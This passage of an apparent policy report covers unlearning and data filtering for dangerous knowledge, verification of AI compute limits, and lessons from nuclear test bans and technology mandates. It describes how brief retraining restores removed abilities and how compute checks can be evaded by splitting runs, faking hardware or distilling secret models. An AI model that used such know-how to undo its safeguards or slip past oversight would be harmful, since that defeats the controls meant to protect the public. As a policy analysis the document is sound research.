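Deeb and Roger also taught the model invented birthdays for invented people in a short extra round of training, then applied unlearning. Two of the three methods removed most of this knowledge, and less than 35% came back. Tests that rely on freshly taught facts may therefore make a method look more thorough than it is.

### Models that never learned

Deeb and Roger dismissed filtering the data and rerunning the training as impractical because the datasets are so large. That objection is fair for a model that already exists, but a developer can filter the data for the next one. Ten months later, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance*, and the filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, and used a list of suspicious terms to discard about 8% of the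 documents. In one version, a small classifier restored some harmless documents that the list had flagged.

The filtered models did no worse on general tests. Earlier safeguards, added after training, usually failed within a few hundred steps of retraining. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on 305 million tokens of text related to biological threats. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid the best rival method but did not make the filtered models better at the dangerous questions.

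The filtered models' resistance to retraining is large compared with earlier methods but small in absolute terms. The 305 million tokens used in retraining are about 1/1,800 of the original training, and the retraining took 17 hours on two graphics chips, which might cost $100 to rent. O'Brien and colleagues expect suitable text to be harder to get than chips, which is plausible but untested for a determined attacker. The filtered models could also answer questions about biological threats when given a passage containing the answer. No defence the researchers tried withstood retraining combined with supplied passages. Filtering seems to work for precise facts but not for general tendencies such as abusive language.

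Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents from training data, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. An unfiltered model needed only 1/7,000 of the computing power to predict medical text as well as their largest token-filtered model, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. Barez and colleagues had worried that a model without dangerous knowledge might not recognise danger. The results eased one version of that worry, because the filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did.

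In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression. They filtered medical documents out of the training data, then used some of those documents at every fiftieth step to push the model away from medical knowledge. They measured how much medical text an attacker would need to make each model predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered one. The table gives their results for models with about one billion weights.

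| Method | Medical text needed (millions of tokens) | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 | 0.0005% |
| Filtering documents, then representation misdirection | 0.15 | 0.0007% |
| Filtering tokens | 0.23 | 0.001% |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 2.09 | 0.01% |

Suppressing knowledge during training is 20 times as resistant to reversal as filtering alone, but an attacker can still reverse it with about 16 long novels' worth of text. The advantage grew with model size, which is encouraging, but the largest models tested were tiny by commercial standards.

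In this experiment, document filtering failed after 0.1 million tokens, while the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* lasted for 305 million. Both results can be right because the studies used different tests, and their models differed in size and subject. Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting when a model could predict medical articles, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tested whether it could answer questions about biological threats. The factor of 7,000 measures how much knowledge the filter withheld, while the token counts measure how quickly someone can restore it.

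Experts' forecasts about unlearning have been poor. In early 2024 they were confident that unlearned knowledge would stay hidden, but that confidence lasted seven months. The view that filtering was impractical lasted ten. Bogen and colleagues' conceptual argument that a user can reintroduce forgotten information in a prompt has held up much better. *Deep Ignorance* did this by supplying passages. So experts could judge in advance what removing data could never guarantee, but not how well a particular method would perform.

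### Why a failed attack proves little

Suppose an official thinks there is an 80% chance that dangerous knowledge remains in a model, and hires testers who would find it half the time if it were there. If they find nothing, the probability falls only to

0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2) = 0.67.

A second failed attempt to extract the knowledge would reduce the probability that it remains in the model to 0.5, but only if the second team's chances of success were independent of the first team's, which is not true of teams who read the same research. A regulator can therefore refute a claim of unlearning with one successful extraction, but failed attempts can only gradually increase its confidence that the claim is true. Deeb and Roger accept that their own test has this limit. A method that hid each fact in a different part of the model might pass the test without removing anything.

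Evidence that removal failed also needs careful interpretation. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the WMDP biology questions right, so a model can score far above chance without knowing any biology. An attacker who retrains a model may also teach it the answers again. A comparison model that never saw the data helps with both problems. In the test with invented birthdays, the comparison model scored at most 31% after the same retraining, so a much higher score would show that the knowledge had survived.

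Evo 2's developers filtered the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the biological model's training data. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), researchers improved some of the model's risky abilities by training it on the missing genomes. Nobody has compared Evo 2 with an unfiltered version, so nobody can say how much protection the filter gave.

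A legal test would have to specify the attacker's access, budget and goal, and the model used for comparison. For example, a rule might give testers the weights, 300 million tokens of relevant text and a week on eight chips. The model would pass if its score on questions the developer had never seen stayed within two percentage points of the comparison model's score. The test would also need enough questions. With 314 answers, Deeb and Roger had a margin of error of about 5.5 points, and reducing it to two points would take about 2,400 answers.

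The comparison is the expensive part, because training a second leading model costs about as much as training the first. Developers could instead train pairs of small models and extrapolate, but the suppression experiments show that resistance can change greatly with size. Deeb and Roger's design also works only for facts that reveal nothing about one another, and an ability such as writing code cannot easily be split into such pieces. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists estimating a model's worst behaviour under realistic tampering as an unsolved problem.

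### What regulators have ordered

In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's national data protection authorities, issued an opinion on AI models trained on personal data. The Board treats a model as anonymous, and so outside the GDPR, only if the likelihood of extracting someone's data from it is insignificant, considering all the means that people are reasonably likely to use. In effect, the opinion limits how much effort by an attacker a model must withstand, but it doesn't give a number. If a company trained a model unlawfully, the authorities may order the company to erase the data or, where that is proportionate, the whole model.

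The US Federal Trade Commission has already ordered companies to delete models. In 2021 it made Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, delete face-recognition algorithms developed with users' pictures. It issued similar orders to the company formerly called Weight Watchers in 2022 and to the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023. Deleting a model removes the need to test what information it retains. That is a reasonable remedy for a small model with one purpose, but Bogen and colleagues consider it extreme to erase a general-purpose model because one person asked for deletion.

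For personal data, the evidence supports a conditional rule. Exact removal is already possible, so there is no reason to wait for it or force anyone to invent it. The main difficulty is its cost. A company could delete the record from its training data at once, suppress it in the model's outputs, and leave it out when it next trains a model from scratch. The rule would also need a date by which the company must retire the old model, or it could keep using that model indefinitely. Barez and colleagues warn that approximate unlearning damages a model a little with each request, and that the damage accumulates. Handling requests in batches through retraining would also avoid this problem.

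Courts have not settled which kind of unlearning copyright law requires. In November 2025 a London judge ruled that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because its weights do not store the pictures it learned from. A week later a Munich court held that song lyrics memorised by OpenAI's models were reproductions inside the weights. If the London judge is right, developers may only need to control outputs, but the Munich ruling implies that they must remove memorised text from the weights. Bogen and colleagues recommend that judges ask whether a company took reasonable steps rather than whether its outputs are perfect. That standard suits models on a company's own servers, where the company can repair a filter after a failure. A court could define "reasonable" more precisely by requiring companies to adopt better methods once independent tests show that they are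 better.

### Weights that nobody can recall

A developer who publishes a model's weights cannot get them back. Governments have mostly put off deciding how to handle this risk. In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act. A year later the White House's AI Action Plan encouraged open-weight models. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers of the most advanced models to use safeguards that can withstand attacks such as further training, but it does not specify how much training.

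For the few models that could seriously help someone cause mass deaths, the evidence favours withholding the weights until a safeguard passes a test like the one above. Unlearning after training should not count, because brief retraining has repeatedly undone it. Filtering the training data deserves more credit, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) ranks it among the most durable defences now available, though it advises developers not to rely on it alone. Filtering may be enough against casual misuse, or where the withheld knowledge is hard to find elsewhere. A filtered model can still use passages supplied to it, but O'Brien and colleagues note that this matters less because someone who can find the passage could read it without the model's help. A government would have to announce the test before training begins, because a developer cannot filter the data once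 the model is trained.

The case for requiring all developers to filter is weaker. Methods are improving quickly, so a deadline might bring results, but filtering gives whoever decides what to remove control over what a model can know. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could use alignment methods, warns that developers or governments could use filtering to suppress information they dislike. A release test for dangerous abilities limits that power better than a general filtering requirement, because it applies to fewer models and lets developers choose their method.

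The benefits of open weights, such as independent research and less concentrated power, also count against holding back too many models, as does competition. The Singapore Consensus notes that advanced open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only several months. If only one country imposes a release test, it may delay the danger by little more than that.

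## Verifying limits on computing power: what could be checked, and when

Anyone can copy a model's weights, but training a leading model takes thousands of expensive chips and a lot of electricity, so some people would limit training instead. A government would cap the number of operations a developer may use, or require a licence above a certain number, and outsiders would check that developers complied. According to Ansari, computing power, or compute, attracts regulators because outsiders can detect the buildings and power that large training runs need, governments can deny people advanced chips, and operations can be counted. Rival states would need such compliance checks before agreeing to any common halt.

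Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, say inspectors must confirm that developers' declarations about their large training runs are true and that nobody is carrying out large runs in secret. They interviewed 18 experts and described six largely independent ways to check: security features inside chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, sensors that record data such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They found a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified, but they expect cheats to be able to get around the first three methods, which are technical, until much more research is done.

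The other three need no new technology. If 200 people know about a secret project and each has a 1% chance a year of reporting it, the chance that someone does is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. If the state picks loyal staff and cuts each person's chance to 0.1%, the figure drops to 18%. Nobody knows which estimate is closer to the truth for a real project.

Ansari's ratings of the technical mechanisms vary widely.

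| Mechanism | What it could show | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Whether declared chips are really there | Currently deployable |
| Power monitoring | Where large amounts of computing take place | Currently deployable as a coarse signal; near-term for singling out AI |
| Signal-delay location checks | That a chip is near a given server | Near-term in software; requires R&D in tamper-resistant hardware |
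| Training records | How a developer produced a model | Requires R&D |
| On-chip meters and off-switches | How many operations a chip has performed, with a means of stopping it | Requires R&D |

He puts six of his 20 mechanisms at the core of a treaty, and four of those six still need research. He based the ratings on published literature, so secret work may be further ahead.

### Inspecting data centres and reading their meters

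The simplest method is on-site inspection. An operator declares its chips and their serial numbers, and inspectors check a random sample. If 5% of the chips are missing, a sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, even in a very large data centre.

That calculation assumes that inspectors can recognise a real chip. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that the men allegedly replaced servers they had already shipped with non-working replicas bearing manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Inspectors could have exposed the replicas by switching them on, but not by checking more stickers. Avellar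 and Grunewald also suggest ordering owners to deliver particular chips to a nearby American embassy within 24 to 48 hours. Data centres already replace about nine chips in every 2,000 each year, so removing a few more would be a small burden.

Inspectors also need to find undeclared sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) relied heavily on inspecting declared facilities in Iraq and missed a secret nuclear weapons programme. Data centres are easier to find if they use a lot of power. An Nvidia H100 chip performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If it averages 40% of that, it completes about 3 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days, so a run of 10²⁶ operations in that time needs some 32,000 chips. Including servers and cooling, these would draw about 45 megawatts, which should show up in grid records and as heat in infrared images. A run of 10²⁵ operations needs only 4.5 megawatts,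 as much as many ordinary industrial sites use. Newer chips need less power for the same work.

A developer can also slow the run down or split it up. Spreading 10²⁶ operations over a year reduces the load to about 11 megawatts. A RAND analysis cited by Ansari found that BLOOM's developers, who trained the open model with 5.8 × 10²³ operations, could have disguised the run as 58 separate jobs. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections. The machines that trained one of these, INTELLECT-1, synchronised only once every 38 minutes. It is unclear whether models trained this way can keep up with the leading ones.

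### Checking where a chip is

Signal-delay checks are the most advanced of the newer mechanisms, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own version. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and that the servers that send the challenges would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. These are small amounts for a company of Nvidia's size.

A chip's owner can delay its reply, so *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) concludes that enforcement needs honest servers close to the chips. A rule would also have to treat a missing reply as a failure, since no signal can show that an unresponsive chip is outside China. The method also gives no information between export and installation, while the chip is in a crate.

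The size of the circle also depends on how fast the verifier assumes signals travel. The 750-kilometre circle for a five-millisecond reply assumes the speed of light. Light in glass fibre travels about a third slower, and internet routes are indirect, so a verifier might assume a lower speed and draw a circle of perhaps 330 kilometres. A smuggler with a direct private fibre line could then be 500 kilometres away and still appear to be inside it.

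To deal with stolen keys, *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) proposes recognising each chip by physical quirks in its hardware, which are harder to copy than keys. *5G CATS* (2026) notes that existing schemes only produce a report and leave somebody else to act on it, and proposes a separate security chip to do the enforcement itself. Both are research proposals.

People may have disagreed less in private than in public about whether these checks were feasible. Nvidia belongs to the trade association that called the Chip Security Act's mechanisms potentially infeasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Representative Bill Foster said that Nvidia's representatives had answered the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", though never in writing.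 Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. If Foster is right, lawmakers who relied on the industry's public statements would have misjudged the technology, which is the problem that advocates of forcing describe. The Senate has been considering the bill alongside two others on chip security.

A location check does not show who is using a chip. Chinese companies have rented Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing any. Since 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Officials cannot enforce that rule by using signal delays to locate chips, because the chips are where they should be. They need to know who the data centres' customers are. Avellar and Grunewald suggest auditing the capacity that cloud providers supply to each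 customer, but rate such audits as new and only moderately effective. The agency responsible also has a small budget and outdated technology, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt that the $450 million the administration requested for 2027 would fully solve these problems.

### Records that show how a model was trained

A treaty that limits training needs evidence about what the chips did. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to get it, building on an earlier idea called proof-of-learning. The method has four steps:

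1. Software on each chip occasionally takes a snapshot of the model's weights and logs a hash of it, a short code that changes if the weights change.
2. The developer declares its training runs and keeps a transcript of each one, including the data, the code and saved copies of the weights.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random and check that every logged hash matches a declared run.
4. They rerun randomly chosen segments of the training and check that the results agree with the transcript.

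The third step requires inspecting relatively few chips. If a secret run used 1% of a country's registered chips, a random sample of 299 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If the run used 0.1%, inspectors would need a sample of about 3,000 for the same chance. This works only if inspectors know about all the chips and the logging software records their use accurately.

The fourth step is more difficult. Chips do not always produce exactly the same result twice, so inspectors have to accept small differences, and a developer can try to hide cheating within that tolerance. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to fool a partial rerun as an open problem. Rerunning also takes a lot of computing power. Checking 1% of a run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 1,000 H100s for a month. Purely mathematical proofs would spare the developer from showing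 anyone the transcript, but Shavit judged them too inefficient and suggested that both sides agree on a neutral group of computers for the reruns. Ansari notes that existing schemes rely on rules of thumb and that nobody has proved them secure.

### Meters and off-switches inside the chip

A chip that counted its own operations would make many of these checks unnecessary. The cheapest of the three proposed versions uses counters already in the H100, but engineers intended those for debugging, and anyone who can alter the chip's software can access them.

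James Petrie's design spreads thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip. Each holds an allowance that shrinks as the chip runs, and a regulator tops it up with a cryptographically signed licence. If the allowance runs out, the block corrupts the chip's calculations. A block needs under 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari doubts that blocks so small leave enough room for defences against attackers who infer secrets from changes in power use.

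The third design puts a separate processor inside a sealed enclosure, where it monitors everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) calls this device a flexHEG, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes ways to build one. If someone breaks the seal, the device erases its secrets and can permanently disable the chip. Governments could change the rules it enforces as their agreements changed. The design's proponents are confident that "some variant of this proposal is technically feasible", but accept that early versions may be less secure and that strong physical protection could take several years. As of April 2026, nobody had built either of the newer designs, so no physical copy had been tested against attack.

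In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer argued publicly against putting kill switches and back doors in chips, because hackers and hostile governments could exploit any built-in control. China's internet regulator had just summoned the company over suspected back doors in chips it sold there, so Nvidia also had a commercial reason to speak up. The security argument is strong against a secret switch, but weaker against a publicly documented one that experts can inspect. Deciding who would control the switch is a harder problem, because importing countries will resist buying chips that Washington can turn off. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring approval from several governments, though nobody has worked out that arrangement in detail.

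On-chip meters may need five and a half to eight years. Four of those years are for deployment, because new chips replace old ones slowly. If the world's stock of chips doubles every year, chips made before meters were introduced will be only a sixteenth of the total after four years. But those older chips will still perform as many operations as before, and developers will be able to do much more with each operation.

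### Whether a verified limit would restrain capability

Baker and colleagues point out that even if all these mechanisms worked, inspectors could prove that a developer had stayed under a limit without showing that the limit addressed the danger.

Governments have written two main thresholds into law: 10²⁵ operations in the EU and 10²⁶ in the now-revoked US order of 2023. Anthropic notes that California's law on advanced models, SB 53, also uses 10²⁶. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* traces the high American thresholds to the 2023 order, and adds that the EU can also designate smaller models that pose a systemic risk.

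Fixed compute thresholds go out of date in two ways. As chips get cheaper, more models cross them. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, a research group, concludes that regulators must either cope with large numbers of models or raise the threshold. Meanwhile, better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so a fixed threshold misses models that it would once have caught. One estimate, based on Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, is that efficiency rises about sixfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* puts the gain at between 16 and 60 times. It tracks the model that reaches each level of capability with the least compute, which may be the better measure of how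 soon a latecomer can catch up.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time until a tenth of the compute is enough |
|---|---|
| 6 times | 15 months |
| 16 times | 10 months |
| 60 times | 7 months |

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic published data on its model training in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. The revoked American order would therefore have missed most of a leading developer's models that year. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, drew the same conclusion about relying on that figure alone. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he also said that a 10²⁶ threshold had left an incident involving Hugging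 Face, a site for sharing models, outside regulation.

Anthropic's June proposal to Congress would set a lower threshold, requiring independent safety tests above 10²⁵, according to Quartz (2026). McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals because he believes its training is more efficient. Researchers cited by Ansari had instead recommended that the EU raise its threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶. A higher threshold avoids paperwork for more ordinary models but could miss dangerous ones. As a compromise, *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) suggests using compute only to select models for closer examination, then deciding on safeguards after testing them. LawAI, a legal research institute, thinks any threshold will become obsolete and advises making it quick and easy to update.

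A cap on computing power has to do more than a filter. Ansari reports that the compute used to train leading systems has doubled about every six months, or fourfold a year. With efficiency also improving sixfold a year, effective compute grows 24-fold a year. A cap that froze the size of training runs would leave the sixfold growth from efficiency, so progress would slow a good deal but continue. Efficiency gains might also speed up as AI does more of the research, as McCandlish expects. A cap on each run would still let a company use its remaining chips for the experiments that find those gains. A limit on total compute would restrict those experiments too, but would interfere with far more ordinary business.

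Developers could also shift their effort to whatever the cap leaves out. One of several loopholes Ansari lists is to train a large model in secret, never release it, and use its answers to teach a smaller model that stays under the threshold. Radar Digital reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, had almost identical scores at the end of pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. But their scores on Anthropic's index of overall capability rose from 130 to 133 to 140 because of later training by trial and reward. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories pace themselves by pretraining scores. Kaplan warned in response that limiting pretraining alone could push developers towards more training by trial and reward, which has its own safety risks. He would rather combine tests of finished models' abilities with measures of how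 well they can evade monitoring and how much they contribute to building their successors.

Measures of a model's abilities are closer to what people fear, but much harder to check from outside. Inspectors can count chips and read electricity meters without seeing the model, but to measure its abilities they need access to it, which rival governments are unlikely to grant.

Anthropic's disclosure alarmed some supporters of an international agreement. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, called it very bad news for proposals that depend on verifying compute. One such proposal, Plan A, assumed that developers could safely publish better algorithms because monitors would be watching every cluster big enough to exploit them. Vladimir Nesov replied that the phrase "most" Claude models leaves open the possibility that the strongest ones used more compute. He estimated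 that reproducing Claude Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's strongest models, would still take about 10²⁶ operations even with the newest methods. His figure is an informed guess, but he is right that the important quantity is the compute needed for the most dangerous capabilities.

Verification would become harder as efficiency improves, however. Suppose a capability needs 10²⁶ operations today and efficiency rises sixfold a year. To keep it out of reach, a government would have to cut the cap to about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations after one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two. About 900 H100s could finish a run at the two-year cap in 90 days using little more than a megawatt, so an inspector would have to find one ordinary-sized building.

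### The nuclear test ban

Diplomats faced a similar problem with nuclear tests, which were easy to detect in the air but not underground. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva for the Conference of Experts. They concluded that 160 to 170 stations on land and about ten ships could monitor a ban down to roughly five kilotons, a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb, if inspectors could visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Their knowledge of underground explosions came mainly from one American test of 1.7 kilotons.

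The forecast was in doubt within months. American tests in October 1958 produced weaker tremors than expected, so more earthquakes could be mistaken for explosions of a given size. In 1959 Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, calculated that setting off a bomb in a large enough cavity might weaken its signal by a factor of up to 300, making a 20-kiloton explosion look like one of 0.07 kilotons. The idea was untested when he proposed it. In 1966 American engineers set off a small nuclear charge in a cavity in a Mississippi salt dome, and the signal was about 70 times weaker, enough to make 20 kilotons look like 0.3. Latter's maximum was about four times the measured figure, but the 1958 forecast had still underestimated the difficulty. As with watermarks and unlearning, experts identified the weakness before anyone tested it, but only an experiment showed how serious it was.

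Negotiators of the nuclear test ban went ahead before they knew whether small underground tests could be reliably detected. In 1960 the Americans proposed to ban underground tests only above a certain seismic magnitude and to do joint research on smaller ones, but the talks collapsed after the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane. By early 1963 the Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and the Soviet government would accept no more than three. That August they signed a treaty that left out underground tests and banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could check with its own instruments.

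Around the time of Latter's calculation, the United States began its Vela programme to improve detection. The programme funded seismology and satellites, and helped set up a worldwide network of about 120 standard seismograph stations. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. For years American officials suspected Soviet violations, partly because they based their estimates of Soviet explosions on the rock in Nevada, which absorbs more of the tremor than the rock at the main Soviet site. In 1988 each side measured an explosion at the other's test site, and the treaty came into force in 1990. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 banned every test and provided for a network of 337 monitoring stations and laboratories. In 2006 the unfinished network detected a North Korean test of less than a kiloton.

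The method was to ban what the parties could check, pay for research on the rest, and extend the ban as detection improved. It let governments agree without first settling the argument about muffled explosions, and it greatly reduced radioactive fallout. But it did much less to stop weapons development, because the two superpowers had left underground testing legal and carried out more than a thousand such tests after 1963. Better detection did not guarantee agreement either. The US Senate rejected the 1996 treaty in 1999, partly over verification, and the treaty has never come into force.

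A similar approach for AI would cap only the largest training runs, which inspectors can find by their power use, while governments fund training records and meters. This is close to Ansari's advice to build on what already works. He also quotes Baker's earlier judgement that, with preparation, the problems of verifying AI agreements could be reduced to a level that nuclear arms control managed successfully.

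The comparison with nuclear test bans is weakest in three places. An underground explosion shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away whether or not the country testing cooperates, whereas computing leaves little trace beyond heat and electricity use, so AI inspectors would need more access than seismologists did. Ansari adds that anyone can copy a model's weights, so catching a violation late may not undo it. Finally, a kiloton stayed the same during the 33 years diplomats took to get from the partial ban of 1963 to the full ban of 1996, so each improvement in detection brought seismologists closer to a fixed target. The number of operations needed for a given AI capability, however, falls every year.

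## Do mandates bring the missing technology into being?

Governments paid for much of the research that made small nuclear tests detectable. Advocates of technology forcing expect a legal deadline to make companies do such research at their own expense. Their usual example is the catalytic converter, which carmakers fitted in 1975 to meet limits that nobody knew how to meet when Congress set them. But one success can't show how often the method works, and American lawmakers and regulators have since had worse results with electric cars, fuel made from woody plants and the scanning of shipping containers.

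### Electric cars in California

In September 1990 the California Air Resources Board ordered large carmakers to offer cars with no exhaust pollution, to reduce smog. These cars had to make up 2% of the carmakers' sales in the state in 1998, 5% in 2001 and 10% in 2003. In practice only battery cars could comply.

General Motors had shown a prototype battery car, the Impact, that January. In Davis Vanguard's *The Mandate Might Be Cancelled, but Net Zero Lives On* (2026), Daniel Sperling, a transport researcher who later joined the board, remembers early prototypes as "quiet and smooth", but their batteries cost too much and stored too little for most drivers. GM developed the Impact into the EV1 and leased about 1,100 of them. *California's Electric Car Culture* (2024), a post on the law blog Legal Planet, suggests that the mandate may have prompted the EV1. The rule cannot have inspired the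 prototype, which came eight months earlier, but it may have persuaded GM to put the car into production.

The board reviewed the rule every two years and revised it several times, as Collantes recounts in *The California Zero-Emission Vehicle Mandate* (2005). In 1995 a panel of battery experts advised that advanced batteries would not be ready by 1998. The next year the board dropped the 2% and 5% stages and kept only the 10% stage for 2003. In return, the seven largest carmakers promised to put up to 3,750 cars with advanced batteries on the road as a trial. Later revisions let companies meet much of the remaining requirement with hybrids and very clean petrol cars. In 2002 carmakers won a court order that stopped the board from enforcing the rule for the next two model years.

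By 2003 the carmakers had delivered a few thousand electric cars, and GM was taking back its EV1s to crush most of them. The original schedule of California's mandate could have put as many as 150,000 on the road by then, according to a Los Angeles Times op-ed, *Will California's second zero-emissions car mandate avoid the failures of the first* (2022), which blames industry disinformation and timid officials. The Public Policy Institute of California (2007) instead blamed the mandate's design. It concluded that the programme may have overreached and had so far done little to make companies improve the cost or performance of battery cars.

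Plug-in cars, including hybrids that can run on petrol, passed 10% of new car sales in California in 2021, 18 years after the original deadline, and reached about 25% in 2023. How much of this the 1990 rule caused is still disputed. *The Zero Emission Vehicle Program*, by the environmental group NRDC, calls the programme, which ten other states had adopted, one of the largest single policy drivers of electric-car production in the country.

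The best evidence of the rule's influence is the money Tesla made from it. A carmaker that sells more clean cars than the rule requires can sell credits to one that falls short. In early 2013 Tesla reported its first quarterly profit, $11 million, after selling $68 million of zero-emission credits. According to Davis Vanguard, Tesla has earned over $10 billion from regulatory credits since 2017, though that total includes credits under other emissions rules. The revised mandate therefore helped keep a new company alive, though the original had failed to make established carmakers invent a battery.

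The battery came largely from elsewhere. Sony sold the first lithium-ion cells for camcorders in 1991, and makers of laptops and phones then paid for years of improvement. By US Department of Energy estimates, the cost of a lithium-ion car battery fell about 90% between 2008 and 2023, while China and Europe were also subsidising electric cars. The mandate probably led to earlier sales of electric cars once the battery was nearly good enough, but there is little evidence that it produced the battery.

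### Fuel from woody plants

In 2007, when nobody was making cellulosic biofuel on a commercial scale, Congress ordered refiners and importers to blend rising amounts of it into American transport fuel. The fuel is made from tough plant material, such as switchgrass or farm waste, which is harder to break down than the starch in maize. The targets rose from 100 million gallons in 2010 to 16 billion in 2022.

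Congress required the EPA to forecast the next year's production each November, based on an estimate from the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics office. If the forecast fell short of the target, the EPA had to lower the requirement to match it. The table gives the results for the first three years, mostly from the D.C. Circuit's *American Petroleum Institute v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2013).

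| Millions of gallons | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target in the 2007 law | 100 | 250 | 500 |
| EIA forecast | 5.0 | 3.9 | 6.9 |
| EPA forecast | 5.0 | 6.6 | 8.7 |
| Produced | 0 | 0 | about 0.02 |

The forecasts were too high even after officials had cut the targets by 95% or more. The EIA and the EPA both relied heavily on what the owners of planned factories told them. The EIA assumed that a new commercial plant would run at a quarter of its capacity in its first year, while the EPA used the owners' start-up dates. Biofuel start-ups, unlike the carmakers of 1972, had reason to overstate what they could build, because optimism attracted investors and kept the requirement high. An official judging feasibility in advance has to know whether a company has such a reason.

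The EPA also admitted that it wanted its figure to promote the industry's growth. The American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade body, sued, and in January 2013 the court ruled that Congress had asked for an accurate forecast, so the agency could not deliberately risk overestimating. The judges said an agency may still base a standard on future technology if there are no "theoretical objections" to it and the agency can name the main steps left and give plausible reasons to expect the industry to complete them in time.

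The judges objected that the EPA was putting pressure on the wrong industry. Refiners lacked the expertise and the plants to make cellulosic fuel, and the producers who had them faced no penalty. They paraphrased the policy as "Do a good job, cellulosic fuel producers. If you fail, we'll fine your customers."

The fine was also small. In 2012, a refiner that could not find the fuel could buy a waiver credit from the government for 78 cents a gallon, so the whole industry faced a bill of about $8 million. That money went to the government, so producers could not spend it on research. After the ruling, the EPA withdrew the 2012 requirement and refunded the payments.

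The ruling moved the mandate much closer to a technology-following rule, because the law now guaranteed a market only for the fuel that officials already expected producers to make. The EPA had warned that low projections could depress the market and become self-fulfilling. That worry is reasonable in theory, but producers had made nothing in 2010 or 2011, when the requirement was well above zero, so a lack of customers had not held them back.

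Investors did respond to the mandate. Abengoa, DuPont and POET each built a large cellulosic ethanol plant in the Midwest, but all three had closed or paused production by the end of 2019. In 2014 the EPA began counting gas from landfills and farm digesters as cellulosic fuel, which raised the totals. For 2022 the agency required 630 million gallons of cellulosic fuel, about 4% of the original target, and nearly all of that was this gas, which trucks burn in place of diesel. The statistics therefore show growth in a fuel that was not the main one Congress had in mind.

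### Scanning every container

After the attacks of September 2001, American officials feared that terrorists might hide a nuclear weapon in a shipping container. In 2006 Congress ordered a pilot project to scan containers at three foreign ports. It also adopted a technology-following rule, telling the Department of Homeland Security to extend scanning to every container. The department was to do this "not before" it had found that the system worked, according to the text published by the Senate Commerce Committee.

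Congress replaced the earlier text in August 2007, two months before the pilot began. The new text, in the U.S. Code section *Screening and scanning of cargo containers*, bars any container from entering the country after 1 July 2012 unless it was scanned at a foreign port with both an imaging machine and a radiation detector. The department may postpone the date for two years at a time if it certifies that at least two of six conditions hold, such as too many false alarms or a significant effect on trade.

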